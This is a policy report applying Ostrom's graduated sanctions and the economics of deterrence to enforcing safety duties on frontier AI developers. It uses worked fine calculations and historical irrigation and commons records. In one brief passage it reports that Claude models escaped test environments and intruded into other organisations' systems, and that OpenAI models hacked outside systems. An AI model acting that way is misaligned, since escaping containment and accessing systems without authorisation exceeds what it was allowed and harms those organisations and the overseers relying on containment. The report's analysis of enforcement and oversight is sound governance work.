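# Graduated sanctions and distributed monitoring for AI developer compliance

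## AI developers, their safety duties and the basic terms of enforcement

Graduated sanctions are penalties that rise with the seriousness of a breach, the number of earlier breaches, or both. Distributed monitoring is monitoring by several parties independent of one another, such as employees, auditors, rival companies and governments. Spanish irrigators used both methods in the fifteenth century. Researchers now ask whether these methods could hold the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) to their safety duties.

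There are only about six of these companies, and many of their duties to the public are voluntary. Two choices are still open. The first is how to punish a company that breaks a safety rule. It might get a warning or a small fine, with harsher penalties for repeat violations, or it might face a heavy penalty at once. The second is who should monitor compliance. In July 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for regulation. Constantin (2026), in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found that they agreed on independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed on the role of the federal government.

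### The companies and what they owe

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. In December 2026 the main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, the AI business of SpaceX. These five and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge of September 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The group's boundary is unclear. Microsoft and Amazon were represented at the lunch where the others agreed to the accord, but did not sign it (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Yet in May Microsoft had agreed, along with Google and xAI, to let federal officials test its models before release (Washington Examiner, 2026, *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*).

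AI developers have four main safety duties. They should publish a safety framework that sets out which capabilities they regard as dangerous, how they will test for them and what they will do if they find them. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Developers should also test each model before release, report incidents in which a model did harm or escaped control, and secure the model weights, which are the numbers set during training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot get the copy back.

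Laws in California, New York and the European Union make some of AI developers' safety duties binding. The rest are voluntary commitments, though the two overlap. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework lists White House commitments, government evaluations before release and the EU's Code of Practice among the measures already in place. How much the voluntary commitments achieve is debatable. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) credits the companies with spending more on safety infrastructure than any law required, but points out that each company defines safety for itself, judges whether it has met its own definition and chooses what to tell outsiders.

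### Four kinds of lapse

A safety lapse is a breach of one of these duties. Lapses differ so much in their effects on other people that a single penalty would not suit them all, so it helps to sort them into four kinds.

Late or missing paperwork is the mildest violation. For example, a developer might publish its framework a month late or file an incident report with half the fields blank. Outsiders lose information for a while, but no model becomes more dangerous, and the developer can fix the problem by filing what is missing.

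A developer skips a procedure when it omits a required step, such as a pre-release test or a security review, whether or not harm follows. Developers are most tempted to do this in a close race. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which treats AI governance as a failure of coordination between rivals, warns that developers may cut corners on safety checks when a competitor nears a breakthrough. A developer that skipped a test can still run it before the model is released.

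A dangerous release is one in which the model's risks exceed the limits set by law or by the developer's own framework. An example would be publishing the weights of a model that gives usable help with a biological weapon. Once the weights are published, the developer cannot withdraw them as it could a model that runs only on its own servers.

Concealment means hiding, falsifying or destroying evidence that a monitor has a right to see, for example by deleting a test result or misleading an auditor. It can accompany any of the other lapses and makes them less likely to be discovered.

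These violations are not always easy to tell apart. A missing incident report is a paperwork failure if a compliance officer forgot to file it, but concealment if a manager held it back. Distinguishing the two requires evidence of what people knew, which is much harder to get than evidence of a missed deadline.

An incident can occur without any lapse by the company. Mascellino notes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. If a company in that position had followed every containment step it owed and reported on time, the event would be alarming, but there would be no breach to punish. Leaving out a containment check would be a skipped procedure, and withholding the news would be concealment. An enforcer who punishes companies for incidents alone gives them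 a reason to report fewer.

### The four jobs of enforcement

Enforcement sounds like one activity. It is at least four, and different people may be good at each.

Monitoring means gathering information about what a developer does. Finding a breach means deciding, on the evidence, that the developer broke a stated rule. An enforcer then chooses a penalty from the enforcement ladder, an ordered set of responses that might run from a warning to a shutdown. Finally, a developer that has lost its good standing needs a way to earn it back. Good standing is the status of a developer with no recent breach, and it brings lighter scrutiny and lower penalties.

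An employee may see a great deal but be badly placed to judge whether it broke a rule, and an auditor who is competent to judge may have no authority to impose a fine. Under the voluntary commitments, developers have done most of the monitoring, judging and penalizing themselves, and some of it has not been done at all. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* found no forum before which the companies had to justify their safety decisions. The signers of the accord have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, though Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The agreement adds monitoring but does not settle who would choose a penalty.

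In *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, the AI policy writer Miles Brundage divides the field differently, into the three categories of the title. Standards come before enforcement because they define what counts as a breach. Evidence covers monitoring and finding breaches. Incentives include penalties, and Brundage would have Congress set fines for violators and reward companies that report their mistakes honestly. The scheme has no separate category for returning to good standing, which matters once penalties depend on past conduct. If old breaches never lapse, a developer that has reached the most severe level of sanctions stays there however well it behaves afterwards.

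### Detection probability and false alarms

Detection probability is the chance that a breach is both noticed and proved. If monitors notice half of all breaches and can prove 40 percent of those, the detection probability is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 percent.

The number of breaches on record can differ from the number that occurred. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) studied irrigation in Castellón, in eastern Spain, where fifteenth-century books of fines survive. About 1,000 households irrigated there, and each had roughly 25 chances a year to take water illegally. The books show about 200 illegal takings in a year, or 0.8 percent of those 25,000 chances. Ostrom allowed that the guards must have missed some. If they caught half, the true rate was 1.6 percent; if they caught a quarter, it was 3.2 percent. The fine books don't show what share the guards caught. Similarly, a short list of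 known safety lapses at AI companies could reflect good conduct or poor detection. Brundage argues that strong protection for whistleblowers would make a lack of reports some evidence of compliance, because outsiders could then expect to hear of a flagrant violation.

A false alarm is a finding of breach against a developer that complied. When breaches are rare, false alarms can make up a large share of findings even if inspectors seldom report compliant developers. In a hypothetical case, an inspector checks 100 duties, 10 of which developers have breached. The inspector detects half of the breaches and wrongly reports 5 percent of the 90 duties that developers kept. That gives 5 correct findings and an average of 4.5 false ones, so nearly half of the findings are wrong. A stricter standard of proof would reduce false alarms but would usually let more real breaches through.

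### Two senses of graduation

Sanctions can be graduated in two ways, which writers on the subject often conflate but a single schedule can combine. Penalties can increase with the seriousness of the violation, so that concealing a test result carries a heavier penalty than filing a late report, even on a first offence. They can also increase with repetition, so that a second late report is penalised more heavily than the first.

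If sanctions increased only with repetition, a developer would get just a warning for its first dangerous release. But if they depended only on the seriousness of the violation, a developer would pay the same small fine for its tenth late report as for its first, and a rich company could treat the fine as a routine business expense.

Penalties that rise with repeat violations also depend on the record of past findings, so errors in that record can make penalties too harsh. If an inspector with the same 5 percent false-alarm rate checks a fully compliant developer ten times a year, and the errors are independent, the developer has a 40 percent chance of at least one false finding (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and about a 9 percent chance of two or more. It could therefore reach the second penalty level without having done anything wrong. A small first penalty limits the harm from such mistakes, which is one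 of the better reasons for starting low.

### Ostrom's eight principles

Ostrom's book, *Governing the Commons*, is where much of the interest in graduated sanctions comes from. Its subject is the common-pool resource, a resource that many can use and each user depletes, such as a fishery or an irrigation canal. The ecologist Garrett Hardin had argued in 1968 that people would ruin anything they held in common, and many scholars concluded that only private ownership or state control could prevent it. Ostrom studied communities that had managed shared resources by their own rules, some of them for centuries, and drew out eight features that the lasting arrangements tended to have. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, set them out in language that follows the 1990 text. In brief:

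1. Boundaries: it is clear who may draw on the resource and where the resource ends.
2. Congruence: the rules fit local conditions, and what users take is in proportion to what they contribute.
3. Collective choice: most people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them.
4. Monitoring: monitors actively check the resource and the users' behaviour, and they are users themselves or answer to the users.
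5. Graduated sanctions: users who break the rules are likely to receive graduated penalties from other users, from officials who answer to the users, or from both.
6. Conflict resolution: users and officials have quick and cheap local places to settle disputes.
7. Right to organise: outside governments do not challenge the users' right to devise their own institutions.
8. Nested enterprises: where the resource is part of a larger system, all these activities take place in several layers.

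Ostrom's monitoring principle has two conditions, which Cox and colleagues scored separately. Monitors must be present and active, and they must be accountable to the resource's users. The second condition suits a canal, because the people who take the water are also the people who go short when someone steals it. With AI, developers take the actions, but the people at risk are mostly outside the companies. A monitor accountable only to developers might therefore meet the letter of Ostrom's principle while nobody monitors on the public's behalf.

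The principle of graduated sanctions is less strict than its reputation suggests. The original wording has penalties vary "depending on the seriousness and context of the offense" and does not mention repetition. Cox and colleagues add that in their gloss, where sanctions increase with either the severity or the repetition of violations. Context could matter a great deal in practice. Fines in Castellón, for example, were closer to a magistrate's discretion than to a fixed tariff. They came to a few pennies at most and varied with the gravity of the offence, general economic conditions and probably what the farmer could pay.

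The Ostrom Workshop's *Ostrom Design Principles* presents all eight principles as characteristics of robust institutions that are usually absent where management of a shared resource failed. This pattern does not prove that adding graduated sanctions to another institution would improve it, though many later case studies support the principles.

### Why people carry the principles over to AI

Ostrom's principles are attractive partly because AI developers' incentives look like those of people who share a natural resource. A farmer who takes water out of turn gets all of the benefit and bears a fraction of the harm. Similarly, a developer that skips a month of testing gets the whole benefit of an earlier release, while the added risk falls on everyone. Ostrom's cases also offer a middle course between leaving companies alone and regulating them from above. *From Firms to Computation* (2025)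 recommends the principles because they restrain destructive competition within a group and still leave room for experiment. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) uses emissions trading as a model instead.

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) is the fullest attempt so far to apply Ostrom's framework to AI. It rates how far institutions for shared data, computing power, models, knowledge and energy have developed each of Ostrom's functions, and graduated sanctions are among the least developed. In federated learning, for instance, several organisations train one model without pooling their data, and the group can expel a member that misbehaves but has few milder sanctions. The ratings are Garrido-Merchán's own judgement, and they cover shared resources rather than safety breaches by frontier developers.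 The analogy with a canal is weaker for such breaches in four respects.

The first is the number of parties involved. In 1443 the officials of Castellón imposed 441 fines, enough for everyone to learn the fine for a given offence. Six companies will produce far fewer cases, so each penalty will be almost a precedent, but they are also far easier to monitor than 1,000 households.

Wealth is another difference. In September 2026, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion of private funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A fine of $1 million is less than a millionth of that valuation. In Castellón, fines of pennies came with humiliation in front of neighbours, and it is unclear what would have the same effect on a company of this size.

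AI developers' conduct is also much harder to observe. A farmer in Valencia waiting for water could stand by the canal and watch the people ahead in the queue, whereas training and testing happen on a company's own computers, behind trade secrecy. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. People inside the company knew of the warnings long before the public did.

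The last difference, which may be the most serious, is how much harm a single violation can do. When someone takes water illegally, a neighbour loses part of a crop, but the canal is still there next season. In its draft prospectus for investors, which Basu also describes, Anthropic warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A ladder of sanctions that begins with a warning depends on the offender, the enforcer and everyone else still being around for a second offence, which is a safe assumption for late paperwork but may not be for a dangerous release.

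## When a small first penalty deters and when it does not

An enforcer who starts with a small fine relies on the offender caring about the larger penalties that could follow. Simple arithmetic shows how much the offender has to care.

### The condition for a single breach

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, treated offending as an ordinary choice under risk. People break a rule when they expect to do better by breaking it than by spending their time and money on something else. Suppose that a company gains g from a breach, that the detection probability is p, and that the company pays a penalty F if an enforcer proves the breach. On average the breach earns it g − pF, so a company that cares only about averages complies when

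g ≤ pF.

If skipping a safety test saves a developer $50 million and the chance of detection is 20%, the penalty must be at least $250 million ($50 million ÷ 0.2) to deter the developer. A $1 million fine would cost the developer $200,000 on average.

For such a company only the product of p and F matters. Detecting breaches costs money and raising a fine costs very little, so Becker concluded that the cheapest policy against such offenders is to catch very few of them and fine those few enormously. At a detection probability of 1 percent, the fine for the skipped test would be $5 billion. Becker also gave reasons not to go that far, namely that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict and that some offenders like risk. Raising the chance of conviction deters risk-lovers more than raising the punishment by the same percentage, and the data Becker cited on American felonies were consistent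 with this. If executives racing to release a model also like risk, money spent on detection will deter them more than a larger fine.

False alarms also weaken deterrence because they make complying less protective. Polinsky and Shavell (2005) explain in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* that a breach costs the offender the difference between the penalty expected after a breach and the penalty expected without one. If a compliant developer has a probability q of a false finding, the condition becomes g ≤ (p − q)F. With q at 5 percent, the penalty for the skipped test has to rise from $250 million to $333 million.

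### Adding good standing

A company that will deal with the same enforcer for years can lose more than the fine. Let F1 be the first fine, V the company's loss from falling out of good standing, and d the discount factor, which is what a dollar next year is worth to the company today. The company complies when

g ≤ p(F1 + dV).

With a first fine of $1 million and a discount factor of 0.9, V must be ($250 million − $1 million) ÷ 0.9, or about $277 million. The table gives the same calculation for other detection probabilities and for a company that values next year's dollar at 50 cents.

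| Detection probability | Fine needed if nothing follows it | V needed after a $1 million fine, d = 0.9 | V needed after a $1 million fine, d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $1,000 million | $1,110 million | $1,998 million |
| 0.2 | $250 million | $277 million | $498 million |
| 0.5 | $100 million | $110 million | $198 million |
| 0.8 | $62.5 million | $68 million | $123 million |

A small first fine deters only if the later penalty is large and the company believes it will be imposed. If a developer sees only a one-in-four chance that the enforcer will carry out the threat, the $277 million needed to deter it rises to $1.1 billion. Polinsky and Shavell note that behaviour depends on the probabilities and penalties people perceive, and perceptions can lag behind a change in enforcement. A new regulator would face this problem from the start because it would have no record of demoting anyone.

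### Harrington's model

What V consists of also matters. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington proposed the best-known model of good standing to explain a puzzle about American pollution control. As *Regulatory dealing* summarises it, the Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursued the violations it observed, and its expected penalties were small compared with the cost of compliance, yet firms complied much of the time. Harrington's answer was that a regulator can divide firms into two groups, inspect one rarely and the other often, and move firms between them according to their conduct. Gray and Shadbegian (2005) describe firms as anxious to be in the group that the regulator treats as cooperative, because facing enforcement is itself costly.

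Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the model on 114 undergraduates, who played firms. In the good group, a firm had a 20 percent chance of inspection each round and paid 50 experimental dollars if caught violating. In the bad group, the chance was 50 percent and the fine was 300. A firm caught violating in the good group moved to the bad one. A firm that inspectors found complying in the bad group had a 90 percent chance of returning to the good one in some sequences of rounds and a 10 percent chance in others.

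Suppose compliance costs a firm 200 a round. The average fine for cheating in the bad group is 0.5 × 300, or 150, so a firm that considered only the current round would cheat. But complying is cheaper in the long run if the chance of return is 90 percent. With a discount factor of 0.9, the model gives a long-run cost of about 877 for a demoted firm that complies until it gets out and cheats once it is back, against 1,500 for one that always cheats. If the chance of return is only 10 percent, the first figure rises to about 1,737 and cheating becomes the better choice. A harsh lower tier that firms can almost never leave therefore removes their reason to reform.

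In the good group, the average fine is only 10. The threat of demotion raises the expected cost of cheating to about 60, which is still far below 200, so the firm cheats until someone catches it. The only firms that always comply in this model are those whose compliance costs are below the average first fine, the same condition as in the one-period case. Good standing gives these firms no extra reason to comply, because a firm that intends to comply after demotion will pay no fines in the bad group and so loses nothing by being there.

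The students behaved roughly as the model predicts, but the difference between the groups was smaller. When compliance cost 200 and return was likely, they complied 11 percent of the time in the good group and 63 percent in the bad one. If they had calculated perfectly, the rates would have been 0 and 100 percent.

For an AI developer, the $277 million therefore has to include losses that a demoted company bears even while it complies, such as longer waits before each release, extra audits or exclusion from government contracts. The threat of a much larger second fine isn't enough by itself, because a developer could skip one test, pay the $1 million if caught and comply from then on.

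Other economists have questioned how widely Harrington's explanation applies. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, found that the results depend heavily on the assumption that all firms are identical and their compliance costs are known, and may not hold otherwise. *Regulatory dealing* offers a rival explanation, in which the agency overlooks some violations in return for better compliance elsewhere. High compliance alongside low fines is therefore weak evidence that firms comply because they fear demotion. *The Harrington Paradox Squared* proposes making good standing depend on adopting cleaner technology as well as on past compliance, which strengthens deterrence by changing the mix of firms in the industry.

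### Reasons to start low

The simplest reason for a small first penalty is that some breaches are mistakes. Stigler (1974, first published 1970) observed in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* that a first-time offender may have broken the law almost by accident and be very unlikely to do it again, so a heavy penalty would be wasted. Inspectors also make mistakes. A compliant company is less likely to be wrongly found in breach twice than once, so moving some of the punishment from the first finding to the second punishes innocent companies less.

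A small first fine does not protect compliant developers from false findings if they also lose their good standing after the first finding. A compliant developer with a 5 percent risk of a false finding then expects to lose 0.05 × $250 million, or $12.5 million, the same as under a flat $250 million fine. To protect compliant developers, the enforcer must also delay the loss of standing until a second finding. But a developer that plans only one breach would then save $50 million at an average cost of $200,000. Only more accurate inspection can improve both the protection of compliant developers and the deterrence of single breaches.

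Delaying a penalty makes more sense when a company can repair the breach. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, give a two-period example in which violations occur at a plant by chance and the plant can clear them only by investing. A regulator that fines every outstanding violation penalizes the plant before it has had time to fix anything. If the regulator instead fines only plants that have a second violation before clearing the first, plants have the same incentive to invest and pay less in fines. Fining only plants that failed to invest is better still, because nobody pays if the threat works. The example fits a missing incident report quite well, but it fits a deliberately skipped test less well, because the violation was not an accident and the developer has already had the chance to comply.

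Offenders also differ. Iwasa and Lee (2013) conclude, in the words of their title, that "Graduated punishment is efficient in resource management if people are heterogeneous." One can see why by treating past breaches as evidence about the offender, as Stigler did when he compared choosing a penalty to statistical inference. Suppose that one developer in five is careless and breaches a certain duty half the time, while the others breach it 5 percent of the time. If the enforcer checks a developer once and finds a breach, there is a 71 percent chance that the developer is careless. If a second check also finds a breach, the chance rises to 96 percent, so the enforcer can reasonably be much harsher. But with only about six companies to observe and few breaches on record, enforcers of AI rules would have to guess how many developers are careless and how often each kind commits a breach.

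The law sometimes caps first fines, as the AI rules now in force do. Müller and Schmitz show in *Overdeterrence of Repeat Offenders When Penalties for First-Time Offenders are Restricted* that it is then typically best to punish repeat offenders more than their later offences alone would justify, because the prospect of the later fine helps deter the first offence. Their argument supports raising later fines to make up for a capped first fine, but it gives no reason to choose a low first fine where the law allows a higher one.

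Marginal deterrence, the incentive to commit a smaller offence rather than a larger one, is a reason to make penalties rise with the seriousness of the offence. In Stigler's example, a thief who will lose a hand for taking five dollars might as well take $5,000. Similarly, if the penalty for a late report were a shutdown, a developer that had missed the deadline would risk nothing more by falsifying the report. Polinsky and Shavell show that it can be right to set the fine for minor offences so low that it deters too few of them, because some offenders will commit them instead of worse ones. They add that when the same inspection can uncover many kinds of breach, the enforcer has to inspect often enough to deter the serious ones, and at that rate modest fines are enough to deter the rest.

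Unlike the arguments above, *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, centres on a company's attitude. The book is the source of the enforcement pyramid, in which the regulator starts with persuasion and escalates only when the company fails to respond. The steps above persuasion are a warning letter, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of the licence and finally its revocation. The regulator moves back down when the company reforms. Ayres and Braithwaite argued that many companies comply out of a sense of responsibility and that punishing them at the outset causes resentment and legal resistance. Companies that act on calculated self-interest will still comply at the lower levels if they believe the regulator is prepared to escalate.

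So the pyramid relies on the same belief as the condition containing V. A regulator of frontier developers might find the penalties at the top hard to use, because a government that counts on a company for defence or economic growth will hesitate to shut it down, and the company will know this.

### Reasons to start high

A low first penalty lets every company break the rules cheaply once, and often more than once. If each skipped test has a 20 percent chance of being detected, a developer can expect to skip five tests, and save $250 million, by the time it pays the first $1 million penalty.

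Economists have found it surprisingly hard to show that penalties should rise with repetition. *A Note on the Optimal Punishment for Repeat Offenders* (Emons 2001) concludes that they should fall. In its model, an offender can break the law twice and has a fixed amount of wealth to cover both fines. An offender who breaks the law at every opportunity risks the first fine each time but pays the second only if caught both times, so money reserved for the second fine deters less. The enforcer can therefore deter offences with the lowest probability of detection by taking all the offender's wealth for the first offence and nothing for the second. Suppose that a breach brings a company $50 million and the company has $1 billion to lose. Fines of $250 million and then $750 million require a detection probability of 20 percent. Two equal fines of $500 million require 10 percent, and a first fine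 of $1 billion with no second fine requires only 5.3 percent.

The result depends on offenders having limited wealth. OpenAI, at its reported valuation of $1.4 trillion, could pay $250 million many times over, so a large first fine would leave plenty for a second. The argument is stronger for a small developer that one fine could bankrupt. Motchenkova (2014), in *Cost minimizing sequential punishment policies for repeat offenders*, also derived falling penalties, explicitly assuming identical offenders with limited wealth, gains that the government can observe perfectly, and a government that commits to its policy in advance. Commitment is difficult because a government may be tempted to fine a second offence after promising not to. Emons (2004), in *Subgame-Perfect Punishment for Repeat Offenders*, found that a revenue-seeking government would keep to the falling schedule if the gain and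 harm from the offence were not too large, and that otherwise equal penalties were best.

Accidental offenses can reverse the result. *Escalating penalties for repeat offenders* (Emons, 2007) found that when even law-abiding people sometimes offend by accident, penalties should fall with each repeat offense if the gain from offending is small and rise if it is large. When the gain is large, rising penalties make honesty more attractive because an honest company seldom reaches the second penalty. *A Model of Optimal Fines for Repeat Offenders* also has mixed results across its four cases, with penalties that may rise in one, fall in another, and stay the same in the remaining two.

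Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *On Offense History and the Theory of Deterrence*, are more favourable to escalation. They showed that punishing repeat offenders more harshly can be optimal, because a conviction deters more if it also increases the penalty for future offences. But as Emons (2001) describes their result, the best policy may impose the maximum penalty on young first offenders and old repeat offenders, and be lenient only to those whose first offence comes late. Applied to AI, this would reserve the small first fine for developers with years of clean inspections, while newcomers would face the maximum fine for a first offence.

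A little evidence comes from outside the models. In a laboratory experiment, *Penalty Structures and Deterrence in a Two-Stage Model* found that fines that fell after the first offence reduced risky behaviour more than fines that rose. Shimshack and Ward (2018) estimated that under the US Clean Water Act an additional sanction deters ten times as many violations when regulators direct it at infrequent violators, mainly because regulators seldom have to carry out the threat. Both findings count against leniency towards a first offence, at least where the offence is deliberate.

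Irreversible harm is a more serious objection than any of these, because no schedule of fines answers it. The condition g ≤ pF compares the company's gain with the expected penalty and leaves out the harm to everyone else. Polinsky and Shavell's basic rule accounts for that harm by setting the fine at the harm divided by the detection probability. If a dangerous release could do $1 trillion of damage and the detection probability were 0.2, the fine would be $5 trillion, more than three times OpenAI's valuation. A company cannot pay more than it has, so the threat of a fine would deter too little, however early the fine came.

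The alternative is what Polinsky and Shavell call incapacitation: taking away the power to do harm, for example by withdrawing a driver's licence or a firm's right to operate in some line of business. They point out that the same logic can justify acting before any offence occurs. For dangerous AI releases, that would mean requiring permission in advance. Graduated penalties could still cover the related paperwork.

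Deferred penalties also fail to deter companies that give little weight to the future. A developer may expect to be out of business, or so far ahead that no regulator can sanction it, by the time the loss of standing takes effect. In the table, cutting d from 0.9 to 0.5 raises the necessary V from $277 million to $498 million, and the necessary V grows without limit as d approaches zero. Decision-makers may be more short-sighted than the company, since a manager who will leave next year with a bonus for an early release bears none of V. Polinsky and Shavell argue that making employees personally liable may help where a company cannot control its staff through pay and dismissal.

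### Concealment and the discount for self-reporting

Raising a penalty makes hiding the breach more valuable. Suppose a developer can cut its probability of detection from 0.2 to 0.05 by deleting test records. Deletion saves it an average of $37.5 million if the penalty is $250 million, and $150 million if the penalty is $1 billion.

The standard remedy is a discount for companies that report their own breaches. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, an offender faces a $1,000 fine with a 10 percent chance of detection, for an average penalty of $100. If the fine after self-reporting is $99, offenders will report, and offending remains almost as costly as before. For the skipped test, the discounted penalty would be just under $50 million. Self-reporting saves the enforcer the cost of an investigation and may leave time to limit the harm. For example, a developer that reports the skipped test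 before release can still run it.

The discount has to apply to everything the developer would lose. If a developer that reports itself pays only $1 million but also forfeits its good standing, reporting brings a certain loss worth $250 million, while keeping quiet brings only a 20 percent chance of the same loss, so it will keep quiet. A developer that reports its own breach must therefore lose little or none of its standing.

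Deterrence is harder when a developer can conceal a breach. If the developer in the example can delete its records, the average penalty for staying silent drops to 0.05 × $250 million, or $12.5 million. It would then report only if the discounted penalty were below that, so a breach that saves $50 million would cost it less than $12.5 million. To restore deterrence, the enforcer has to punish concealment separately and heavily. A total penalty of $1 billion for a concealed breach brings the average back to $50 million, provided that one concealed breach in 20 is still discovered. This is a good argument for putting concealment high on the enforcement ladder, even for a first offence.

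A company can also avoid finding violations it would have to report by not looking for them. Polinsky and Shavell, citing Arlen (1994), note that corporations may have a perverse incentive not to monitor their employees if discovering and reporting a violation would make the corporation liable. A developer that never tests a model for dangerous capabilities has no bad results to disclose, so reduced penalties for self-reporting need to be paired with an enforceable duty to test.

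### Keeping developers in the scheme

Heavy penalties can also drive companies away. A developer can refuse to join a voluntary scheme such as the White House accord, or leave it later, and even under binding law it may be able to move some of its work elsewhere. A company that intends to comply would worry about the size of the fines mainly because it could be fined by mistake. Polinsky and Shavell note that mistaken convictions discourage people from taking part in an activity at all.

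Suppose that membership of a scheme is worth $80 million a year to a developer, through access to government contracts and public trust, and that complying costs $50 million, leaving a gain of $30 million before any fines for false findings. With a detection probability of 20 percent and a false-alarm probability of 5 percent, complying is better than cheating if the fine is at least $50 million ÷ 0.15, or $333 million. Honest members still do better to stay if the fine is no more than $30 million ÷ 0.05, or $600 million.

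If false alarms rise to 8 percent, no fine can both deter cheating and keep honest members. Deterring cheating takes a fine of at least $417 million, but honest members will leave if the fine exceeds $375 million.

Better detection widens the range of fines that work without costing honest members anything. If the detection probability rises from 20 to 50 percent and false alarms stay at 5 percent, the minimum fine falls from $333 million to $111 million while the maximum remains $600 million. If more accurate inspection instead cuts false alarms from 5 to 2 percent and the detection probability stays at 20 percent, the minimum falls to $278 million and the maximum rises to $1.5 billion.

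## Graduated sanctions in fisheries, irrigation and other shared resources

Farmers and fishers have used small first penalties for centuries, and some kept careful records. A small fine deters people only if detection is very likely or something worse follows. The Spanish records suggest that small fines worked mainly because detection was very likely.

### Penny fines in Castellón

Castellón's officials could impose heavy fines but hardly ever did. The 499 fines of 1486 were for much the same mix of offences as the 441 of 1443. About 42 percent were for taking water, and the rest were for harm to others, such as flooding a road. Guards brought two-thirds of the cases and farmers the other third. According to Ostrom, who took the figures from the historian Thomas Glick, the accuser kept a third of each fine and the syndic, the canal's chief officer, received the rest.

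Two-thirds of a year's offenders appeared in the books only once. Among the rest, 41 percent had two entries and 12 percent, or about one in 25 of all offenders, had more than five. If penalties had risen with each repeat offense, these people would have received large ones. But *Water Theft As Social Insurance* (Donna and Espín-Sánchez, 2019) points out that Glick found no repeat offender who received a large punishment. One of the best-known cases behind Ostrom's principle therefore supports grading penalties by seriousness but not by repetition.

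Farmers could keep fines so low because they monitored water use so closely. In Valencia, where the canals were run in a similar way, water passed down each channel in a fixed order, and each farmer took as much as the crops needed before the next farmer's turn. Anyone not ready at the gate missed a turn, so the next in line was always there to watch. Paid ditch-riders patrolled the canals, the farmers watched the ditch-riders, and a syndic who allocated water unfairly could lose the job. In Castellón, about a third of the irrigators had an encounter with a guard in any given year, so everyone continued to think that violations were likely to be caught.

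In Valencia, syndics also took no part in deciding disputes from their own canals. The syndics of seven canals met every Thursday outside the cathedral and heard cases without lawyers, in front of a crowd. Murcia drew the members of its court by lot each month from about 30 irrigation communities.

### Second offences in Mula

The town of Mula, near Murcia, offers a better test of penalties that rise for repeat offences, because its trial records run for almost a century. Donna and Espín-Sánchez read the notes of all 282 trials for water offences there between 1851 and 1948. Land in Mula did not come with water, so farmers bought it at a weekly auction, in units of three hours' flow, from a corporation of water owners. Some 200 of the roughly 500 farmers owned shares in the corporation. The owners elected the judges from among themselves, and nobody could appeal to another court.

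Farmers could steal water by opening the gates beside their own plots. A flooded field was easy to spot, and the auction records showed whether its owner had bought water for that day, so a thief was likely to be noticed. The judges convicted in 175 trials, fewer than two a year. The by-laws capped the fine at 25 pesetas, about a week's wage, but the average fine was about 5 pesetas, a day's wage. Thieves also had to pay for the water they had stolen. In one trial in August 1906, the judges fined the defendants two pesetas each because it was their first offence, and warned them that the fine would be higher if they did it again.

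When detection is nearly certain, such a schedule deters anyone who can afford to buy water, because a thief pays for the water plus a fine. But if the water was worth 10 pesetas and the fine was 5, theft cost more on average than buying only if the chance of detection was above two-thirds.

Some farmers stole water knowing that the guards would catch them, because they had no cash for the auction, nobody would lend to them, and their trees would otherwise die. Donna and Espín-Sánchez argue that the small first fine served these farmers as insurance, while the larger fine for a second theft restrained those who were merely greedy. Farmers who stole in a mild drought also lost the clean record they might need in a worse one. This loss is the V of the deterrence condition, and it mattered even to farmers who meant to be honest, since any of them might one day run short of cash.

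The records support the argument only in part. Donna and Espín-Sánchez find that the judges punished repeat offenders more harshly for the same offence, but only seven of the 282 trials involved a repeat offender, and nobody was tried a third time. The records would look like this if the threat of harsher punishment worked, but also if few farmers ever wanted to steal, and there is no comparison with a similar town that charged a flat fine. They estimate that the recorded rate of theft was about a hundredth of Castellón's, with the same uncertainty about thefts the guards missed.

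The judges of Mula also considered what defendants could afford. They imposed larger fines on wealthier defendants, and smaller fines when the victim was wealthier. They exceeded the 25-peseta cap in only two cases. A miller who stole twice in one week paid 50 pesetas, and five wealthy men who plotted to block the main canal and cheat at the auction paid an average of 65 each.

The insurance argument doesn't apply to a skipped safety test. In Mula, the victim was one farmer, the judges could put a price on the loss, and the thief paid it. A developer that skips a test because it is short of money shifts a risk onto millions of people, and nobody can calculate what it owes each of them.

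### Written schedules on the Dutch commons

Commoners in the eastern Netherlands managed shared pasture, peat and heath through associations called marken, which had written penalties for breaking their rules. *Taking sanctioning seriously* (De Moor, Farjam and colleagues, 2021) reproduces several of these rules in full, including three with penalties that increase for repeat offences.

| Common and year | Offence | First penalty | Second penalty | Third penalty |
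|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coevorden, 1617 | Putting unbranded animals on the common | 1 daalder | 1 daalder more if the owner still fails to brand them within eight days | Confiscation of the animals |
| Exel, 1621 | Keeping more sheep than allowed | 6 stuivers per sheep | 12 stuivers per sheep | An amount to be decided |
| Raalterwoold, 1806 | Collecting manure | 2 gulden | 6 gulden | 12 gulden, and 12 for each later offence |

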